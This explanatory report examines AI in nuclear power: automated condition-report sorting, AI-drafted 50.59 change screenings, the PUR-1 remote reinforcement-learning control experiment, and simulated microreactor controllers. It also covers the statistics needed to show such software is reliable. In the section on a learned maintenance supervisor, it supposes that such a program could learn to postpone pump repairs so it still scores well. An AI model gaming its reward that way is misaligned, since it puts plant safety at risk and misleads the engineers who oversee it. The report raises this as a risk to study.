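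In July 2026, Nuclearn added live measurements with Equipment AI, which combines sensor data with maintenance records and plant documents to help engineers diagnose alarms, according to *Nuclearn Launches Equipment AI for Real-Time Alarm Diagnosis and Insight*, a company announcement reposted by Marlin (2026). The announcement describes engineers as the users, so the final step, a display for operators, remains conjecture. However, an engineer who gets a diagnosis from the software during a disturbance could telephone the control room, and the advice would then reach the crew without anyone having approved an advisory system.

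Southern Nuclear's slides also describe a model, still in development, to predict trouble before an alarm. It uses weather, equipment history, operators' logs and sensor data to identify conditions that lead to automatic shutdowns or power reductions. The company called it a "Shoot for Mars scenario" and was reconsidering which type of model to use. If it worked, managers would presumably want to act on its forecasts, for instance by postponing a test or lowering power in advance.

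In the control room, the crew would check the advice against its instruments and procedures. The crew is most likely to miss a mistake when the current problem looks like past ones but has a different cause. For example, if most past reports of a falling water level involved a faulty gauge, the search could find those reports and suggest checking the gauge when the system actually has a leak. A crew with ten minutes to act might spend five of them on the gauge.

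### Automatic sorting decides what gets attention

A single plant can produce 10,000 to 20,000 condition reports a year, according to *Using Machine Learning to Mitigate Risk in Nuclear Power Plants* by Jensen Hughes, an engineering firm that develops sorting software. When the firm wrote this, an engineer had to review every report for a "functional failure", meaning that equipment important to safety had stopped doing its job. Most reports are far less serious. Reuters Events' *AI gains ground in nuclear industry* describes reports on everything from broken office chairs to leaks and broken piping.

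Utilities have worked on automating this review for years. The power company Exelon presented its project at an August 2021 workshop, according to the agenda in NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops*. Southern Nuclear's software now predicts each report's priority, its trend category and the manager responsible for it. The priority affects how soon someone acts. The trend category affects whether related problems are noticed, since four reports of oil under similar pumps show up as a pattern only if they are in the same category.

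In the traditional process, a screening committee reads the condition reports. *AI in Nuclear Operations*, by the consulting firm ScottMadden, argues that plants should ask "whether every condition report still needs to reach that committee at all". Under this approach, the software classifies the reports and people review the exceptions. The worker who found the defect and the manager who receives the report can still object to a wrong classification, but the committee can't, because it never sees reports that the software has marked as routine.

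#### Nuclearn's figures

The best-known figures on automatic sorting are that Nuclearn's software handled 87 per cent of more than 38,000 condition reports automatically and saved over 5,600 hours of engineering time. They appear to come from *Why We Invested in Nuclearn*, an article by SJF Ventures, an investment firm that had just put money into the company. The figures are therefore promotional, and no independent evaluation supports them.

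SJF Ventures attributes the result to "one case", but doesn't name the plant or give the period. The case combined two products, one that sorts reports and one that evaluates equipment failures under the NRC's Maintenance Rule, which requires plants to monitor how well their maintenance works. At Jensen Hughes' rates, 38,000 reports would be about two to four years of work at a single plant. The saving is roughly ten minutes per automated report.

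The result is also well above the vendor's general estimate. Nuclearn's *Backlogs are risk* assumes about 40 reports a day, 15 minutes of manual screening for each, and automatic handling of about half, which would save a plant around 1,800 hours a year.

SJF Ventures also claims "99.95% accuracy in regulatory-critical decision support", but the article doesn't say which decisions the figure covers or who determined the right answers. If it applied to every automated report, the software would have made about 17 mistakes. Jensen Hughes' *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Manual Incident Report Review by 60%* describes a method that draws on how employees classified earlier reports. If a vendor also used such records to measure accuracy, the score would show how often the software agreed with past staff, including when they were wrong.

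High accuracy is also easy to achieve when serious cases are rare. If one report in 2,000 described a functional failure, a program that marked every report "no failure" would be 99.95 per cent accurate but miss every failure. Plant staff need to know what share of serious reports the software misses, but SJF Ventures doesn't give that number.

#### How many mistakes would matter?

If the error rate were higher, at 1 per cent, the software would make about 330 mistakes in roughly 33,000 automatic classifications (87 per cent of 38,000). Many would be harmless, such as treating a broken chair as urgent, which would waste a few minutes of somebody's time. But if the software marks a leaking emergency pump as routine, the leak may stay unrepaired until the pump is needed.

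Assume also that one automated report in fifty needs prompt attention, which makes 660 important reports. The overall error rate doesn't show how many of these the software missed:

| Share of important reports missed | Important reports marked routine | Other mistakes | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 7 | about 323 | 330 |
| 10% | 66 | 264 | 330 |
| 50% | 330 | 0 | 330 |

The last row is extreme, but software could plausibly do worse on important reports than on the rest, because serious faults are rarer and give it fewer examples to learn from. The software could also miss fewer important reports than the table suggests. If it passes most of the serious or unclear reports to people, fewer than one in fifty of those it handles alone will be important. A missed report also needn't lead to a failure, since a later test or a second worker may find the same leak.

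A plant could have people reread some of the automated reports. Rereading a random 5 per cent sample, or 1,650 reports, would take about 410 hours at 15 minutes each, a small part of the time saved. It would probably find about 16 mistakes of all kinds. But if the software had missed seven important reports, the sample would most likely contain none of them. To find rare mistakes, the plant would need a larger sample or one that concentrates on equipment important to safety.

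### AI drafts the screening of plant changes

Plants often change equipment and procedures, and a federal rule, 10 CFR 50.59, determines which changes need the NRC's approval first. Staff first decide whether the rule applies to a change, a step called the applicability determination. They then screen the change for possible effects on the plant's safety design, and carry out a full evaluation if the screening shows one is needed. *Automating 50.59s with AI*, slides Fox presented to the NRC in September 2025, puts the ratio at about a hundred applicability determinations and ten screenings for every full evaluation. Most changes never reach a full evaluation, and a wrong answer at an early step can end the review.

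Fox, Nuclearn's chief executive, asked Claude Opus 4.1, a general-purpose language model, to screen a case involving a missed turbine valve test. The model produced four plausible screening questions, but Fox says the industry's guidance has only two and the model confused different stages of the process. He concluded that simple retrieval-augmented examples "look great, but aren't useable". This fits poorly with Vincent's claim that grounding prevents invention, although Vincent was describing Nuclearn's own product rather than a general model.

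Nuclearn splits the work among several AI agents, each a program with a narrow task. One finds the relevant technical specifications, another searches the plant's safety analysis report, and a third assesses technical adequacy. A fourth challenges the result, as engineers do when they independently verify one another's work. An applicability determination alone takes more than 80 calls to a language model.

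Smaller tasks are easier to get right, but a long chain of them has more places to fail. If each of 80 calls were correct 99.9 per cent of the time and the errors were independent, about 8 per cent of determinations would contain at least one error. Many of those errors wouldn't change the final answer, and the agent that challenges the first agent's work might catch others. That agent is a weaker check than a second engineer if it uses the same model and documents as the first, because it may miss the same errors. Fox says the system combines a general model with Nuclearn's own, but he doesn't say whether the checking agent differs from the agents it checks.

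He describes the applicability determination and the screening as "deployable today", and the full evaluation as possible but difficult. He answers "Maybe" to whether the generated report has enough technical rigour, but is much surer of its value as a research aid. None of this shows that a plant has relied on an AI-drafted screening for a real change. Southern Nuclear comes close with a "reportability screener", but that tool helps with a different regulatory question, whether the plant must report an event to the NRC.

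A qualified person would presumably still sign the screening. The trade association NEI teaches screening in a three-day introductory course, *Initial 10 CFR 50.59 Screening Qualification Training*. But the signer would be reviewing a finished argument and might not repeat the search behind it. If the draft failed to account for one sentence in the safety analysis, the plant could make a change that needed NRC approval without requesting it. The NRC would then have no application to review and no chance to catch the mistake that way, though an inspector might find it later in the plant's files.

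Fox's slides suggest using the same technology for other complex documents, including "ODMI", an industry abbreviation that refers to operational decision-making. Staff use that process to decide how to run the plant with a known problem. The slides include no example of AI doing this, but they show that the vendor already considers its software suitable for the paperwork behind operating decisions.

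### What people miss without the software

People also make mistakes when they sort reports. Jensen Hughes points out that a functional failure can be as subtle as a part working below full capacity. Nuclearn assumes 40 reports a day at 15 minutes each, so screening would take ten hours of staff time daily. Much of that time goes on trivial defects, so attention is bound to slip. If people misclassified 2 per cent of the 33,000 reports, they would make 660 mistakes, twice as many as the software in the example above.

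The vendors' figures include no comparable human error rate, so they don't show whether the software is more accurate than the staff. A fair test would give both the same reports and have a separate group of experts decide the right answers. It would also need to count missed serious reports separately, because software that halves the total number of mistakes could still be worse for safety if it misses more reports of serious problems, such as leaking pumps.

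Nuclearn argues that a backlog of unfinished work is also dangerous, and the argument is reasonable even though the company profits from it. A correctly classified report does little good if nobody reads it for three weeks. Engineers who spend less time on minor problems, such as broken chairs, could spend more on pumps, provided managers don't use the savings to cut the engineering staff.

The strongest argument for search tools is that they can find what people overlook. A technician preparing to repair a valve may not have time to look through decades of records. If a search by meaning finds an old warning filed under a different name, the repair becomes safer, even if the search misses two other warnings. Burkett says Southern Nuclear's response teams now find such records in minutes, but gives no example of a warning that people had missed. ScottMadden tracked more than 60 AI deployments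 at US nuclear operators and found that roughly 60 per cent were in active use without any quantified operating benefit.

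## Has AI already controlled a reactor?

Idaho National Laboratory (INL), a US Department of Energy research centre, announced in July 2026 that software in another state had adjusted the power of a working reactor. The reactor was PUR-1, a very small research reactor at Purdue University in Indiana. The researchers first used an ordinary automatic controller, which moved a real rod in the reactor. They then added a model trained by reinforcement learning. The published accounts don't make clear whether this model also moved the rod.

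Other research groups have trained controllers on simulated reactors, many of them microreactors, which are small enough to deliver to a remote site. These studies give more detail about how learned controllers behave, but only in simulation.

### PUR-1 and its extra rod

PUR-1 sits in a pool of water about five metres deep. It has 16 fuel elements and three control rods. It has no pumps because the warmed water rises and circulates by itself. Curtiss-Wright, which supplied the control system, says Purdue raised the reactor's licensed power from 1 kilowatt to 10 kilowatts. Ten kilowatts is roughly the heat of five electric kettles. A large power reactor produces about 3,000 megawatts of heat, or 300,000 times as much.

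The reactor is useful for this research because of its electronics. According to *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (Theos, Lau and colleagues, 2026), it was the first US reactor that the NRC licensed to run with fully digital instruments and controls. Its controller monitors and controls more than 2,000 parameters. The measurements leave through a data diode, which lets information travel in only one direction, so an outside computer can read the reactor's instruments but can't send commands to its controls.

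Purdue's engineers therefore put a separate test rig, called CERVEROS, in the same pool. It has its own controller and a motorised actuator that moves a rod back and forth. The rod contains indium foils in a sealed plastic container. Moving it changes the reactor's power slightly, because indium absorbs neutrons and the rod pushes aside some of the water that slows neutrons down. The reactor's detectors pick up the change even though the rig has no connection to the reactor's controls.

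INL says its software moved "an auxiliary control rod", which is almost certainly this one. Theos and colleagues state that outside commands go only to the test rig. The reactor's own system therefore kept control of the three licensed control rods, and the software could change the power only as far as the small extra rod allowed. Bye wanted similar restrictions for his tank controller.

### Why one command a second is fast enough

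Most neutrons in a reactor exist for less than a thousandth of a second. A controller that acts once a second couldn't keep up with a chain reaction that depended on those neutrons alone. But in PUR-1 about 0.75 per cent of the neutrons appear later, when certain fission products decay. Engineers describe the chain reaction by its multiplication factor *k*, the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. Power is steady when *k* equals 1. If *k* rises only slightly above 1, the reaction can't grow without the delayed neutrons. The condition is

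$$k - 1 < \beta, \qquad \beta \approx 0.0075$$

where *β* is the delayed share. Theos and colleagues also use a standard equation that relates the reactivity *ρ*, which is close to *k* − 1, to the period *T*, the time in which power grows by a factor of about 2.7:

$$\rho = \frac{l_p}{T} + \sum_{i=1}^{6} \frac{\beta_i}{1 + \lambda_i T}$$

Here *l*ₚ is the lifetime of the prompt neutrons, which fission releases at once. The delayed neutrons fall into six groups, each with its own share *βᵢ* and decay rate *λᵢ*. With Purdue's values and a period of 60 seconds, the reactivity is about 0.0009, which means *k* is about 0.09 per cent above 1. The power then doubles in roughly 42 seconds, so a controller that reads it every second gets about forty readings per doubling. This part of the physics also applies to power reactors, which depend on delayed neutrons too.

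### The experiment of July 2026

Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) describes three sites working together in real time: the laboratory's high-performance computers in Idaho, Purdue's reactor in Indiana and a Microsoft Azure cloud service in Virginia. The team calculated the control rod's movements and sent them through DeepLynx, the laboratory's data and control platform, to smooth out small fluctuations and keep the power steady. Nobody at Purdue moved a control rod by hand during these adjustments.

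In the first stage, a "digital control loop" adjusted the power. INL doesn't name the type, but Purdue's system includes a PID controller, the standard kind in industry. The initials stand for proportional, integral and derivative, the three terms of its formula:

$$u(t) = K_p e(t) + K_i \int_0^t e(s)\,ds + K_d \frac{de(t)}{dt}$$

The error *e* is the difference between the target power and the measured power, and *u* is the command to the rod. The first term responds to the present error, the second to errors that have built up over time, and the third to how fast the error is changing. Engineers choose the three constants. This kind of controller contains no AI. Model predictive control, the more elaborate alternative at Purdue, contains none either. It forecasts the reactor's response over a short period and picks the best rod movement within limits on power, reactivity and rate of change.

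The second stage added reinforcement learning, which trains a controller by having it try actions and scoring the results. The controller is usually a neural network with thousands of adjustable numbers, so engineers can't work out its behaviour from three constants as they can with a PID controller.

#### Did the learned model move the real rod?

INL says the team "made the loop further autonomous" with a reinforcement learning model. The loop was already moving the real rod, so this suggests that the model then determined its movements. But INL also says the model was "running in software that simulates how physical forces interact within the reactor". That could mean the model controlled only a simulated reactor, or that it ran in the simulation software but sent commands to the real one.

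Nuclear News' *Researchers demonstrate remote real-time adjustment of PUR-1 reactor* (2026) says that the learned model itself simulates the physical forces. This is probably a mistake in retelling INL's account, since a reinforcement learning model normally chooses actions while a separate simulator computes the physics. The paper by Theos and colleagues, published in August, includes reinforcement learning among the methods for moving the extra rod. But it gives results only for PID and model predictive control, and calls autonomous control a potential extension, so it doesn't settle the question either.

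Judging by the wording of INL's press release, the learned model probably did send commands to the real rod. INL introduces the model as an addition to the live loop and then describes "live autonomous reactor adjustments". The release does not include a record of which program issued each command, which would settle the question.

INL also gives no performance figures. It doesn't say how large the fluctuations were before and after, how long the software ran, or whether the learned model did better than the ordinary loop. So even if the learned model moved the rod, the experiment provides no evidence that learning improved the control.

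The laboratory claims a "first" for remote adjustment through a control system spread over several places. Patel (2026), in *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control*, limits the claim to the United States. Neither account says that PUR-1 was the first reactor run by AI.

Throughout the experiment, the reactor's own safety systems could override the outside software. Chris Ritter, who directs INL's scientific computing and AI division, said that with a sufficiently accurate model "you can eventually let AI safely assist in operating" a reactor. His wording is more cautious than the headline's description of the result as "autonomous power control".

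INL presents the work as a contribution to the Genesis Mission, the Department of Energy's programme to speed up nuclear design, licensing, construction and operation with AI. Microsoft, which supplied the cloud service, has a $60 million partnership with the department that covers automated reactor control and licensing paperwork, according to Larson (2026), in *Microsoft’s $60 Million Genesis Mission Commitment Puts Nuclear AI at the Center*. The organisations that announced the result therefore have an interest in more work of this kind.

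### How well Purdue's digital twin matches the reactor

The experiment used a digital twin, a computer model of a particular plant that is updated with measurements from that plant. Theos and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which a twin must also send information back to the plant. They call a model that only receives data a "digital shadow". By that definition, Purdue's model is a twin of the test rig but only a shadow of the reactor's own control rods.

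A detailed simulation of the neutrons in PUR-1 originally took about two hours, and one of heat and water flow took 8.6 hours. The reactor's controller updates every second. The Purdue team therefore trained fast approximations, called surrogate models, on about 2,500 runs of the neutron simulation. The team then compared several parts of the twin with measurements:

| Quantity and model | Compared with | Average difference |
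|---|---|---|
| Pool temperature, detailed simulation | Earlier temperature experiments | 1.37% |
| Neutron flux, detailed simulation | Gold foils irradiated at the core's edge | 6.75% |
| Reactor power, kinetics equations | Recorded operating data | 6.89% |
| Reactor power, complete twin | Measurements over full operating cycles | 9.2% |
| Neutron flux, fast surrogate | The same gold foils | 17.81% |

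Neutron flux is the number of neutrons that pass through a given place each second. The fast surrogate's flux estimates differed from the detailed simulation by 3.62 per cent on average, but from the gold-foil measurements by nearly 18 per cent. The averages cover different places, since the foils were at the edge of the core, where the surrogate is less accurate. Still, a developer who checked the surrogate only against the simulation would have been too confident about its accuracy in the real reactor.

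A controller that reads the real power every second can correct for a 9 per cent error in predicted power at the next reading. The error is more serious if software uses the prediction to decide beforehand whether a movement is safe, because the mistake shows only after the movement has happened.

Delay is another practical limit. In tests at Purdue, encrypting, sending and decrypting the reactor's signals took about 390 milliseconds, which left 610 milliseconds of each one-second cycle for calculation. The estimates of power and multiplication factor were ready within that time, but the three-dimensional picture of the neutron flux sometimes took longer, mainly because the computer was slow to draw it. INL published no equivalent figure for the connection between Idaho, Virginia and Indiana.

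Purdue's engineers also planned for lost data. When readings stop arriving, a program called a Kalman filter starts from the last known state and calculates how the reactor should behave. When readings return, the filter compares them with its predictions and raises an alarm if the difference is too large. The paper's example threshold allows a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm at each check. At one check a second, that would mean about three false alarms a minute, so the system can count alarms over time before treating them as a real fault.

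### Software that advises PUR-1's operators

Much of the Purdue work is about advising operators. Theos and colleagues tested their twin while operators took the reactor from zero to 10 per cent power, then to 65 per cent and back to zero, and repeated the cycle. Before moving a control rod, an operator could use the twin to predict the result. An on-screen panel shows recommended actions and their likely consequences. The operator can also apply an action to the test rig to try advice on a real core without using the reactor's own rods.

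The team designed the twin to forecast about ten seconds ahead, but its temperature model is slower, taking about 100 seconds per run. Its results therefore cover both the time since the operator acted and the next 100 seconds. If the operator acts again during a run, the software starts a new one. This delay is tolerable at PUR-1, where temperatures change slowly, but a crew facing a fast disturbance couldn't wait that long.

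The interface also includes a language model, PUR-1 GPT, that answers questions using retrieval-augmented generation. It searches operator logs, technical specifications and procedures, and can also use live reactor data. In the published example, a user asks about the conditions for the reactor's interlocks. The screen shows the answer, the excerpts it came from and a trace of the steps the software took.

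Under Bye's definition, PUR-1 GPT would be part of the control loop whenever it advised operators at the controls. The paper gives no error rate for PUR-1 GPT's answers. An operator can use the excerpts to check a quoted limit, but they are less useful for checking a judgment that combines the limit with the reactor's current condition.

Stylianos Chatzidakis, the associate director of PUR-1, leads a related project that goes a step further. In Chatzidakis (2023), in *Demonstrating Autonomous Control*, the equipment already included a remote station for monitoring and simulation. By March 2026 the goal was to test "semi-autonomous" control, according to slides by Chatzidakis (2026). The system works in four steps:

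1. **Diagnosis.** Trained models identify what the reactor is doing, such as starting up or holding steady, and look for abnormal readings.
2. **Limits on the choices.** Fixed rules restrict which control actions the software may consider.
3. **Forecast.** Another trained model predicts how the reactor would respond to each remaining action.
4. **Scoring.** The software rejects any action whose forecast breaks a safety limit, scores the others and chooses the highest score.

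The fixed rules are the easiest part to check, since an engineer can list every action they allow. The last step, which rejects unsafe actions, is weaker protection than it seems because it depends on the forecast. If the forecasting model wrongly predicts that an action will stay within the limits, the software will keep that action on its list, so independent protection is still necessary.

### Learned controllers in simulated reactors

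Many microreactor designs use control drums instead of rods. A drum is a cylinder at the edge of the core with neutron-absorbing material on one side, and turning that side towards the fuel slows the chain reaction. *Nuclear Microreactor Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports simulations in which controllers trained by reinforcement learning turned the drums so that the reactor's power followed a changing target.

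A single program couldn't learn to turn several drums independently while keeping the core's power symmetrical. Splitting the job among several cooperating programs solved this without reducing performance. As more random noise was added to the power readings, the learned controllers kept their errors lower than a PID controller did and moved the drums less, which would reduce wear on the machinery.

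The University of Michigan and INL applied the same multi-program method to the Holos-Quad, a microreactor that HolosGen designed to fit in a 40-foot shipping container, according to ANS Nuclear Cafe's *NERS publishes report on machine learning and microreactors* (2025). They wanted the reactor's power output to follow grid demand.

The noise result is encouraging, but the noise was Gaussian, so small errors were common and large ones rare. On Purdue's test rig, the ultrasonic sensor sometimes picked up reflections from nearby objects and gave a false rod position, and the engineers had to move the sensor and filter its readings. A controller that handles Gaussian noise well may still respond badly to an occasional reading that is completely wrong.

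#### Adding a learned signal to an ordinary controller

Engineers can also keep the PID controller and let a learned model add a correction to its command. *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Augment Conventional PID Control* (2025) examines this arrangement for load-following, in which a plant varies its output with demand. In simulated faults, the combined system performed strongly when the learned signal disappeared but less well when the signal stuck at one value, presumably because the PID controller then had to work against a constant false correction. In both cases the PID controller kept the system stable and eventually brought it back to a steady state.

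This is some of the most useful evidence for existing plants, because it tests what happens when the learned part fails. But it covers only two kinds of failure. A learned signal that keeps changing in the wrong direction could be harder to correct than one that is stuck.

#### Deciding when to repair a pump

*A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors* (2025) describes a learned program with a broader role. This supervisor sets the power of a simulated reactor cooled by molten fluoride salt and also manages the maintenance of its pumps, so it can weigh current output against the condition of the equipment.

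A learned supervisor would combine maintenance planning, an off-line task, with power control in one program. If its scoring gave too much weight to electricity production, the program could learn to postpone pump repairs and still score well in simulation.

The supervisor learned on a simplified, fast model of the reactor because training takes many trials and a detailed simulation is too slow to repeat that often. Purdue needed surrogates for the same reason.

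#### A microreactor cooled by sodium

Researchers at the University of New Mexico, partners in Chatzidakis's project, trained neural networks to control a digital twin of the VSLLIM, a proposed microreactor. According to UNM-ISNPS (2026), liquid sodium would circulate through it without pumps. It could produce 1 megawatt of heat for 92 years or 10 megawatts for 5.6 years before running out of fuel. The designers call it "walk-away safe", meaning it should stay safe without human action.

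If that claim about the design is right, the reactor's physics would limit the consequences of any mistake by the learned controller. It would then be wrong to credit the controller with the good outcome, or to expect the same outcome from a reactor that needs pumps to stay cool.

#### A language model for reactor control

Lee, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*, used a language model for the control task itself. They trained SmolLM2, a small, freely available model, and tested it with KOMODO, an open-source reactor simulator. NRC grants partly funded the research, which does not imply that the agency has approved the method for any plant.

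A simulator makes a language model's mistakes easier to catch, because a wrong rod command produces the wrong power in the simulation. But this check detects only mistakes that the simulator can represent. If the simulator simulates the core incorrectly, a command can pass the test and still be unsuitable for the real reactor.

### Digital twins in other countries

Some uses of digital twins outside the United States involve no direct control of a reactor. Theos and colleagues report that the French companies Framatome and Électricité de France use them to train operators and other staff, and that Shanghai Jiao Tong University in China developed one for advanced monitoring, detailed simulation and identifying a reactor's state. They judge that most proposed nuclear twins remain conceptual, fragmented or limited to non-nuclear test equipment, and that only a few have been validated in operating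 reactors.

### Why microreactor developers want autonomy

A reactor that runs continuously needs a crew around the clock, however little electricity it makes. Radaideh, Tunkle and colleagues (2026) call lower operation and maintenance costs a key objective for advanced reactors, especially microreactors, and consider autonomous control essential to achieving it.

A rough calculation shows why. The figures are invented but plausible. Keeping one post filled around the clock takes about five people, once holidays and training are included, so two posts take ten people. If each costs $150,000 a year, the crew costs $1.5 million. The cost per unit of electricity depends on the size of the reactor:

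| Plant, running 95% of the time | Control-room staff | Staff cost per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000-megawatt power plant | 100 people | about $1.80 |
| 5-megawatt microreactor | 10 people | about $36 |
| Ten such microreactors sharing one control room | 10 people | about $3.60 |

The large plant can employ ten times as many people and still pay far less for staff per megawatt-hour. Security guards and maintenance workers would add to the microreactor's disadvantage.

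The last row requires remote operation but not necessarily AI. Ordinary controllers could hold each reactor steady while one crew watched all ten. According to Purdue University's *At Indiana's only nuclear reactor, engineers conduct the first experiments*, Chatzidakis's laboratory is exploring how to monitor and operate advanced reactors remotely, and he gives a fleet of small reactors as an example. The PUR-1 experiment is better evidence for this part of the economic case than for learned control, since the remote connection clearly worked with an ordinary control loop.

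A distant crew does create a need for some local autonomy. If the connection fails, the reactor must either shut down or run steadily on its own until the connection returns. Shutting down is simpler, but a remote town or mine that depends on the reactor would lose its electricity. Ten reactors could also have trouble at once after a storm, for instance, leaving one crew with too much to do. Both problems give developers a reason to want software that can handle more than routine adjustments.

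The hope of saving money by employing fewer people predates the current microreactor projects. Nuclear Energy Insider reported that the Department of Energy gave $3.4 million to a team led by North Carolina State University for early development of a "Nearly Autonomous Management and Control" system. The project aimed to use AI and expert safety analysis to reduce the number of staff at advanced reactors. That aim differs from Lauderdale's assurance that AI should help workers and never replace them.

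### From a ten-kilowatt reactor to a power plant

PUR-1 can reveal problems that a simulation leaves out. Its detectors are noisy, its network loses data, and reflections caused errors in the position sensor on its test rig. The neutrons' response to the rod may also differ from the engineers' model. A controller that fails under these conditions is unfit for a larger plant.

Controlling PUR-1 is limited evidence that AI could control a power reactor, mainly because PUR-1 produces so little heat. In the earlier experiments that Purdue used to check its temperature model, the water near the pool's surface warmed by about 0.2 degrees Celsius an hour. In a pressurized water reactor, moving a rod changes the coolant temperature, which in turn affects the pressure, the amount of steam and the chain reaction itself. Pumps, valves and the turbine add their own effects. Holding PUR-1 steady with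 a small extra rod involves almost none of these interactions.

The same difference affects the safety argument. When PUR-1's protection system stops the chain reaction, there is very little heat left to remove. Just after shutdown, the fuel in a 3,000-megawatt reactor still gives off around 6 per cent of the heat it produced before, or 180 megawatts. That is 18,000 times PUR-1's full licensed power, and the plant's cooling equipment has to remove it. A protection system that can override the controller and drop the control rods is therefore nearly enough to keep PUR-1 safe, but at a power plant, a controller that had disabled a cooling pump could still cause harm after the rods had dropped.

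Simulators can model heat, pumps and accidents, and researchers can repeat a dangerous fault thousands of times without risk. The full-scale simulators used to train plant crews also reproduce the control room, so researchers could use them to test a learned controller and its operators together. But a simulator contains only the faults someone has programmed. Theos and colleagues found that models trained on past or simulated data don't stay reliable when the reactor moves into conditions the data didn't cover. They recommend checking the models regularly against new measurements and retraining them where necessary. A retrained controller would need to be tested again.

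## Can an AI system be shown to be reliable enough?

Before a plant could rely on a learned controller or adviser, its engineers would need evidence that the software fails rarely enough. The gap is wide, as Bye's comparison of 94 per cent accuracy with one failure in a million suggests. (He writes "10E-6", which a computer would read as one in 100,000, but he probably means 10⁻⁶.)

The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) similarly compares the 97.0 per cent accuracy of an image-recognition program with a common requirement for safety-critical systems, an error rate of 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. The 97 per cent figure comes from a 2019 paper, so it doesn't represent the best current AI, but even 99.9 per cent accuracy would leave an error rate a million times too high. The report's committee concluded that existing machine-learning methods can't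 close this gap alone, and that engineers must design systems that fail less often than their machine-learning components do.

### What a reliability target refers to

Bye's figure has no unit, and the unit matters a great deal. A protection system spends nearly all its time waiting, so engineers state its reliability target per demand, as the chance that it fails when needed. A controller works continuously, so they state its target per hour or per year. A controller that acted once a second, with a one-in-a-million chance of error each time, would make about 32 errors a year. A shutdown system needed once a year, with the same chance of failure per demand, would fail on average once in a million years.

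Targets also vary with the function. IEC 61508, a general industrial standard for safety electronics, has four classes. In the weakest, equipment that is rarely needed may fail up to one time in ten when it is called on. In the strictest, it must fail less than one time in 10,000, and equipment that works continuously must have less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. Engineers therefore have to decide what an AI system is for and how often the plant will depend on it before they can set its target.

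### How many tests a target requires

Suppose the software fails with probability *p* on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure probability is below *p*, engineers need enough clean trials that software failing at that rate would get through them only 5 per cent of the time:

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

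The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up slightly. The last column below assumes one simulator running day and night at ten minutes per trial.

| Failure probability to rule out | Trials needed, with no failures | Time on one simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 2 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 7 months |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 57 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 57,000 years |

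Computing time is a lesser problem when testing a controller in a simulated plant, because a thousand copies of the simulator would finish three million trials in about three weeks. A language model's written answers are harder to test because an expert has to mark each one. At five minutes each, three million answers would take 250,000 hours, or about 125 years of one expert's working time.

A single failure raises the number of trials required from 3/*p* to about 4.7/*p*, so 30,000 trials become 47,000. If the developers then fix the fault, the program has changed and, strictly speaking, the trials have to start again.

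Software that is only just good enough will nearly always fail such a test. A program with a true failure rate of one in 10,000 trials has only a 5 per cent chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. For a 90 per cent chance, its failure rate would have to be about one in 285,000.

#### When the trials resemble one another

The 3/*p* rule assumes that each trial provides new information. Suppose engineers write 300 accident scenarios and run each one 100 times with slightly different starting temperatures. They have 30,000 trials, but a controller that handles one version of a scenario will probably handle most of the others. Statisticians use a rough correction for this:

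$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)r}$$

Here *m* is the number of trials in each group and *r* is the correlation between results within a group. With a correlation of only 0.1, the 30,000 trials are equivalent to about 2,750 independent ones. They would support a claim of one failure in about 900, rather than one in 10,000. If all 100 versions of each scenario always gave the same result, the trials would be equivalent to only 300 independent ones.

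The mix of trials also matters. If 1 per cent of the 30,000 trials are accidents, a result with no failures includes only 300 accident trials. That is only enough to rule out a failure probability of one in 100 or higher during accidents, however good the overall figure is.

### What 94 per cent accuracy means in use

An operator who consults an adviser during a disturbance would probably ask more than one question. If each answer is right 94 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in ten answers is

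$$1 - 0.94^{10} \approx 0.46$$

or about 46 per cent. Over a hundred questions it is 99.8 per cent. To bring the ten-question figure down to 1 per cent, each answer would have to be right about 99.9 per cent of the time.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because the ten questions would concern the same event. In the extreme case, the adviser either understands the event and gets all ten answers right, or misunderstands it and gets all ten wrong. The chance of any error is then only 6 per cent, but the wrong answers might agree with one another, which would make the mistake harder to spot.

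### Why accidents are the hard case

Plants run normally nearly all the time, so most of their data come from normal operation. Training usually reduces a model's average error over its data, so rare events have little influence on the model. As with condition reports, a model can therefore score well on average but miss serious cases. The National Academies committee found that current machine-learning components fall short of safety-critical standards partly because their statistical assumptions "discount rare events".

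Developers can give rare events more weight in training or add simulated accidents, but the controller may then also learn the modellers' mistaken assumptions. If the simulator misrepresents one accident in a thousand badly enough to change which action is right, three million simulated runs without a failure would provide no evidence about how the controller would handle those accidents in reality. Engineers therefore couldn't support a claim much better than one failure in a thousand real accidents.

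In *Validation-Gated Multi-Agent Governance for Online Adaptation of Thermal–Hydraulic Surrogate Models*, Lim, Lee and Bang (2026) measured how unfamiliar conditions affect a machine-learning model's forecasts. They used a test loop in South Korea that has the main parts of a pressurized water reactor but a heater instead of nuclear fuel. Their training data covered about two hours and twenty minutes of normal operation, a power reduction and a station blackout experiment. They compared seven types of model and kept the best, which used the last 60 seconds of measurements to predict 77 quantities, such as temperatures, pressures and flows, over the next ten seconds.

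On its own training records, the model's average error was 2.91, a figure that mixes the units of all these quantities. On two new experiments, it was 7.06, and the forecasts exceeded the researchers' warning threshold 56.8 per cent of the time. For one experiment, the team had added a device that removed extra heat. For the other, they had changed only the schedule of power and flow. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the drop in accuracy, because a model normally does best on data it has already seen. The errors also varied widely from run to run. Even so, a change in operating schedule is not unusual at a power plant.

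The team then let the model adapt during the experiments, with fixed checks on every replacement. In the most successful arrangement, language-model agents helped choose the candidates, and the average error fell to 5.72. The system replaced its forecasting model 13 times over six runs. A plant using this method could get better forecasts, but it would need separate evidence for each replacement.

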